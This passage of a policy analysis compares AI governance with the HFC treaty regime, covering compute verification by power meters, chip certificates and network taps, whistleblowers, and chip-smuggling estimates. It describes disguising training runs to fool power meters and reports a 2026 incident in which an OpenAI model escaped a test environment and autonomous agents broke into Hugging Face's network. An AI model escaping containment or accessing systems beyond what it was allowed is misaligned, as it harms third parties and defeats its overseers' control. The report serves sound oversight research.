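The rougher method could still reveal a discrepancy as large as the sevenfold one for HFC-23. If an operator with 49,000 chips declared only 7,000, the declared number would fall far outside the estimated range.

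Malaysia plans to collect similar figures to stop companies from re-exporting restricted chips. Data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power data alone cannot give an accurate chip count and that reliable checks would need physical audits. The bill is due in parliament in 2027 and would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. An analyst quoted in that article warns that companies renting out data centre space may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

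### Can a meter tell what the chips are doing?

A data centre's power use can indicate whether it is training an AI model, as well as how large the site is. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. The pattern is less regular when a data centre is answering users' requests.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the cycle. Their program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest operator would still trigger about three false alarms a day. The team therefore combined a full day's readings into one test designed to raise a false alarm in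 only 0.1 per cent of cases. This test detected 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small training experiment, that disguise required about 93 per cent more computation to get the same result.

These results are promising, but the team simulated the data centres' power use and has not yet tested the method at a real data centre. The meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other kinds of computing could also trigger it.

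Chips could instead record their own activity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe chips that would sign certificates stating which code and data they had used to produce a model. This would give the most detailed view of any method, but they doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

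Separate devices could avoid some of these problems by recording a sample of the data that chips exchange. Inspectors would check whether the traffic matched the work the operator had declared. Such network taps could work with existing chips, but the most thorough versions would need redesigned networking hardware. The developer would also want proof that the taps weren't copying its secrets.

### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

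Inspectors can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but only if they know where to go and the host lets them in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, includes challenge inspections, which a party can request when it suspects a breach. It also relies on whistleblowers and on the United States and China each running its own checks.

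Outside evaluators test what a finished model can do, for example whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. No estimate of computing capacity can show this, but evaluators can test only the models they receive. The arrangements are also new. Six US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

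Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think both could be ready in less than a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to send staff to regular private meetings with inspectors, so that attending one would not identify someone as a whistleblower. A state could still confine a secret project to a small, loyal group, and such projects may need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

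### Why computation is harder to regulate than a gas

The Kigali Amendment assigns each HFC a fixed warming value, but a unit of computation has no comparable stable value because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year. After three years, a developer could reach the capability that originally required 10²⁵ calculations with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the limit. Inspectors could measure the size of every run perfectly and still miss this growth in what a permitted run can achieve. Experts also disagree on where to set the initial limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose upper limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference.

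Unlike HFC-23, software can also be copied easily after it is produced. A developer could train a model at a monitored site and run copies elsewhere, so a complete record of training would not show how many copies exist or who has them.

Emissions leave traces in the atmosphere even when nobody plans to measure them, which is how scientists could detect the rise in CFC-11 emissions years after it began. Old satellite images also show when a data centre was built. But if nobody recorded a site's power use during a training run, an outsider cannot measure it afterwards.

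### What outsiders could see in July 2026

The people an AI system affects can sometimes detect what it has done. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had powered it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI then established that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test.

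Hugging Face was in a similar position to the Gosan station, which can detect HFC-23 from eastern China but cannot identify the factory that emitted it. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's consent to notice the attack, but information from OpenAI helped establish the source. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect.

Outsiders cannot count on noticing every such case. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal a loss of control over AI, a security engineer says of years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Governments also lack a routine way to share what they find. In September, the United States and China discussed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's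 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Could these methods support an agreement?

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six methods: chip records, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A violator would have to defeat all six, and trying to deceive one could create evidence for another. Tampering with chips, for instance, would involve engineers who might talk. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three methods that depend on people. Baker and colleagues also say the technical methods need substantial research before states could trust them.

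Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical about finding hidden chips. They think inspectors could control known data centres and track new chips from the factory, but could not rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues accept that satellite images alone could not rule out such a site either. They would rely more on whistleblowers, intelligence and records of each chip's movements.

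Access is another difficulty, because information that reassures one country can expose another's secrets. The arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument, and *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, applies it to AI. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how a rival's military uses the same data centre. In 1963, seismic measurements could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

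Much therefore depends on how many chips are already hidden when an agreement begins and how quickly training becomes more efficient. Tracking new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, but more efficient training would let its owners do more with the chips they had.

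## What does the HFC record suggest for AI rules placed under an existing treaty?

Judging from the HFC record, new rules placed under an existing treaty can start quickly, but they also inherit the treaty's weaknesses. The six lessons below are inferences from one treaty on industrial gases. Only the lesson about smuggling has much direct evidence from AI, where traders already smuggle chips on a large scale.

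### Who has compared AI rules with the ozone treaty?

Several writers have used the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI governance, usually briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus on the danger, available alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It warns that AI develops faster, involves more varied actors, and affects competition more immediately.

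*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body carry out the most advanced AI research, with a ban on such work elsewhere. It cites the switch from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. The example is awkward because governments later agreed in Kigali to phase down those same HFCs. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, a think tank, draws lessons for a neighbouring field. It credits the treaty's success to a mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties.

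Other proposals model AI governance on different bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature survey, finds suggestions based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IPCC and the physics laboratory CERN. It also describes the view that several overlapping institutions may end up governing AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends shared standards and continuous oversight like those in aviation and shipping. The essay *Look to the Skies* favours ICAO because AI, like aviation, is part of daily life, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start.

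Most of these proposals would copy an older body's design for a new one, and none would put AI rules into the Montreal Protocol. Kigali is better evidence about cases where governments use an existing treaty or agency for a problem it was not created for. The closest AI proposal to this is a declaration led by Finland and Norway in September 2026. More than 30 countries backed its call to build on existing UN mechanisms while exploring whether AI needs a new institution.

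### What was on the table in late 2026?

The main arrangement in the United States was the White House accord on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. President Trump and six companies signed it in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

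Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams by the end of the month to monitor model safety, in addition to hiring the external auditors they had already promised. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question, although her own company sells AI assurance services.

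The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, alongside the incident-warning channel that was still not working in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

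The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to every country. Türkiye has proposed a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore want mandatory testing and incident reporting.

### Wide ratification means little without the main producers

The Kigali Amendment had 121 parties before China joined, but they probably accounted for less than half of world HFC consumption. An AI treaty could similarly attract 150 parties and still cover almost none of the leading developers. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, twenty countries and the European Union called in autumn 2026 for keeping AI under human control, but the United States, China and India did not sign. The article describes the United States and China as the only countries with genuine frontier capability.

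The United States shows little interest in joining a treaty that regulates AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

But countries without leading AI developers may control something those developers need. TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips, is Taiwanese, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories depend on. An agreement that bound these suppliers could restrict AI development even if neither the United States nor China joined. The early parties to Kigali had no similar control over Chinese refrigerant factories.

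### National law can come first

The AIM Act limited American HFC supply ten months before the United States joined the amendment. The total limit stayed in place when EPA loosened equipment rules in 2026, because only Congress can change the Act's yearly percentages.

Recent US AI policy has a weaker legal basis. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed it. A later president could revoke the order, and companies can abandon the accord without breaking the law. The duty to hire an auditor would be much harder to remove if Congress wrote it into a statute.

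This lesson is hard to apply to AI mainly because the AIM Act had unusual support from industry. American manufacturers expected to sell the replacements for HFCs, but a limit on AI capabilities would not give developers a new product to sell. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind.

The Act also followed a schedule that governments had already negotiated in Kigali. It is therefore evidence that a country can legislate before it ratifies an international agreement, but weaker evidence that a country can legislate before any agreement exists. An American AI law would have no agreed schedule to copy.

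### Vague duties are hard to enforce

Air measurements put eastern China's HFC-23 emissions in 2023 at about six times what China reported for the whole country, but they cannot show whether factories destroyed the gas "to the extent practicable".

The White House accord uses similar wording when it says companies must have controls to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the security of a website, and the agent also opens files on another company's server. Even with a complete record, an auditor would have to decide whether the access was unexpected. The company could argue that it had foreseen such behaviour and was monitoring it, as it had promised.

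Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something potentially stricter. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The main difficulty is defining the limits and the milestone. Fauchet supports the idea but asks how anyone would measure the limits and who would monitor them. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways auditors could verify.

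An exact limit in an AI agreement may soon be out of date, so a broad duty might stay useful for longer. The treaty's fund set a 0.1 per cent benchmark for HFC-23, which put a number on the duty without changing the text of the amendment. An AI agreement could likewise state a general duty and let a technical body revise the numbers every year. The HFC record gives this idea only modest support, because the benchmark binds only the countries that accepted the fund's grants.

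### Someone must have to act on the evidence

Scientists have documented the HFC-23 gap for years, but only a government or the treaty's secretariat can open a case, and neither has to. The treaty's parties have asked for more information in four yearly decisions.

The US–China incident channel could run into the same problem. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other.

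The choice of threshold would determine which incidents have to be reported. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 agents took part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, OpenAI and the US government might have had no duty to tell China about the Hugging Face attack.

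The accord's signatories have named a committee of each company's board to review compliance, so each company would largely judge itself. A rule could instead require the auditor to send any finding of unauthorized access to a named government agency, and require the agency to respond by a fixed date.

Such a rule might also reduce the evidence available. Saudi Arabia and India have insisted that nobody use new air monitoring stations for enforcement, and they might refuse to host stations without that assurance. The risk is greater for AI because companies hold most of the records. A developer that faced a penalty for every incident it reported would have less reason to look for incidents. Protecting companies that report promptly could help, but the HFC record includes no test of that.

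### Limits on trade create smuggling

HFC quotas made the gases more expensive inside the EU than outside it, and recent estimates put illegal sales at 20 to 40 per cent of the legal market. US export controls on AI chips have created a similar opportunity for smugglers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, where buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled ones. That is an extra $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip, whereas an HFC smuggler saves about €750 in quota costs on a 12-kilogram cylinder of R-404A.

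Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It combines two estimates, one based on reported diversions outside China and the other on the number of sellers inside China and their typical sales. The table shows the result beside estimates by CNAS (2025), a security think tank, and by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter.

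| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled to China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Both later estimates draw on CNAS's work, so the three are not independent. CNAS's researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, but described the sellers' stock figures as patchy and probably unreliable.

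The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. It would be 600,000 if they found a quarter, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, and 1.5 million if they found a tenth.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production. The central estimate for smuggled chips is about 55 per cent of that number. This is higher than the range for HFCs in Europe, but the chip figure is a total over several years, while the HFC figure covers yearly sales.

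The known cases resemble HFC smuggling in their use of third countries and false documents.

| Case | Size | What investigators or reporters allege | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion | A front company bought servers and brokers sent them on to China | One guilty plea; company not charged |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | The Singaporean company imported far more chips than Nvidia found at its sites | Press reports; not proven |
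| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million | Servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the buyer | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

In the Super Micro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers for a US official to inspect after the real ones had gone to China. The company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

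China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, though the two countries may also classify or value some servers differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found more evidence of diversion in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

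US export controls govern who may buy a chip, but they do not track it after the sale. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators had to reconstruct recent cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. EU rules on HFCs have the same weakness once the gas is on the market.

Chip smuggling may be a poor guide to what would happen under an agreed AI treaty. European governments want to keep illegal HFCs out, but selling restricted American chips is not a crime in China. If China had accepted the limits itself, it would have more reason to enforce them. Chips should also be easier to track than gas, because few factories make them. But the tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would become less reliable if an agreement also covered less advanced chips, which smaller, hidden factories might be able to make.

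Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing capacity abroad. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, the United States announced on 16 November 2026 that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. HFC users have no equivalent option, because the gas must be in the equipment it cools.

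### An existing body brings its gaps with it

Governments that put HFCs under the Montreal Protocol gained expert panels, a fund and a reporting system that already worked. But the monitoring network they took on can locate less than half of HFC-23 emissions, and the fund's next budget is 57 per cent of the lowest estimate of need.

The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, quoted by the International Science Council, argue that the Montreal Protocol's institutions encouraged experiments and helped countries learn from them. Mostafa Tolba, one of the treaty's architects, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Governments began with limited cuts and accepted harder ones as they gained experience.

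An AI agreement under the UN might inherit a slow way of making decisions. UN expert talks on cyber security began in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The talks then deadlocked, and in 2018 the General Assembly created two rival sets of talks. A permanent body now continues the work, but the norms are still not binding.

The Kigali Amendment probably makes regulating AI through an existing body look easier than it would be. HFCs had replaced gases that the Protocol already controlled, so its officials knew the companies and the equipment. No existing agency is as closely connected to AI developers. ICAO has experience with aircraft safety, but it would need different specialists to judge an AI model. Governments that used an established body could end up with its slow procedures and few of the skills they need.

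### How AI differs from refrigerants

Companies that gave up HFCs could switch to other refrigerants and keep selling air conditioners, but a developer that agrees not to build a more capable model has no substitute for it. Persuading AI developers to accept limits could therefore be much harder, and payments like those from the Multilateral Fund might not be enough.

A few countries make nearly all HFCs and a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the two differ less in their number of producers than it first appears. But people can copy a finished AI model and run it elsewhere. Businesses across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese models that anyone can download, so controls on today's leading developers would not reach every user.

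Delay is also more dangerous with AI than with HFCs. Even if the unexplained HFC-23 emissions continued until 2100, they would add less than a hundredth of a degree of warming, so three years of requests for more data did limited damage. AI capabilities can change within months, so a treaty body that meets once a year might still be discussing one generation of models when companies release the next.

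AI's military value may be the biggest obstacle. No government gains a military advantage from venting HFC-23, but the United States restricts chip exports because it fears what rivals could do with AI. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, points out in VOA's report that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Checking that promise would require each country to inspect the other's military systems, which neither government is likely to allow.
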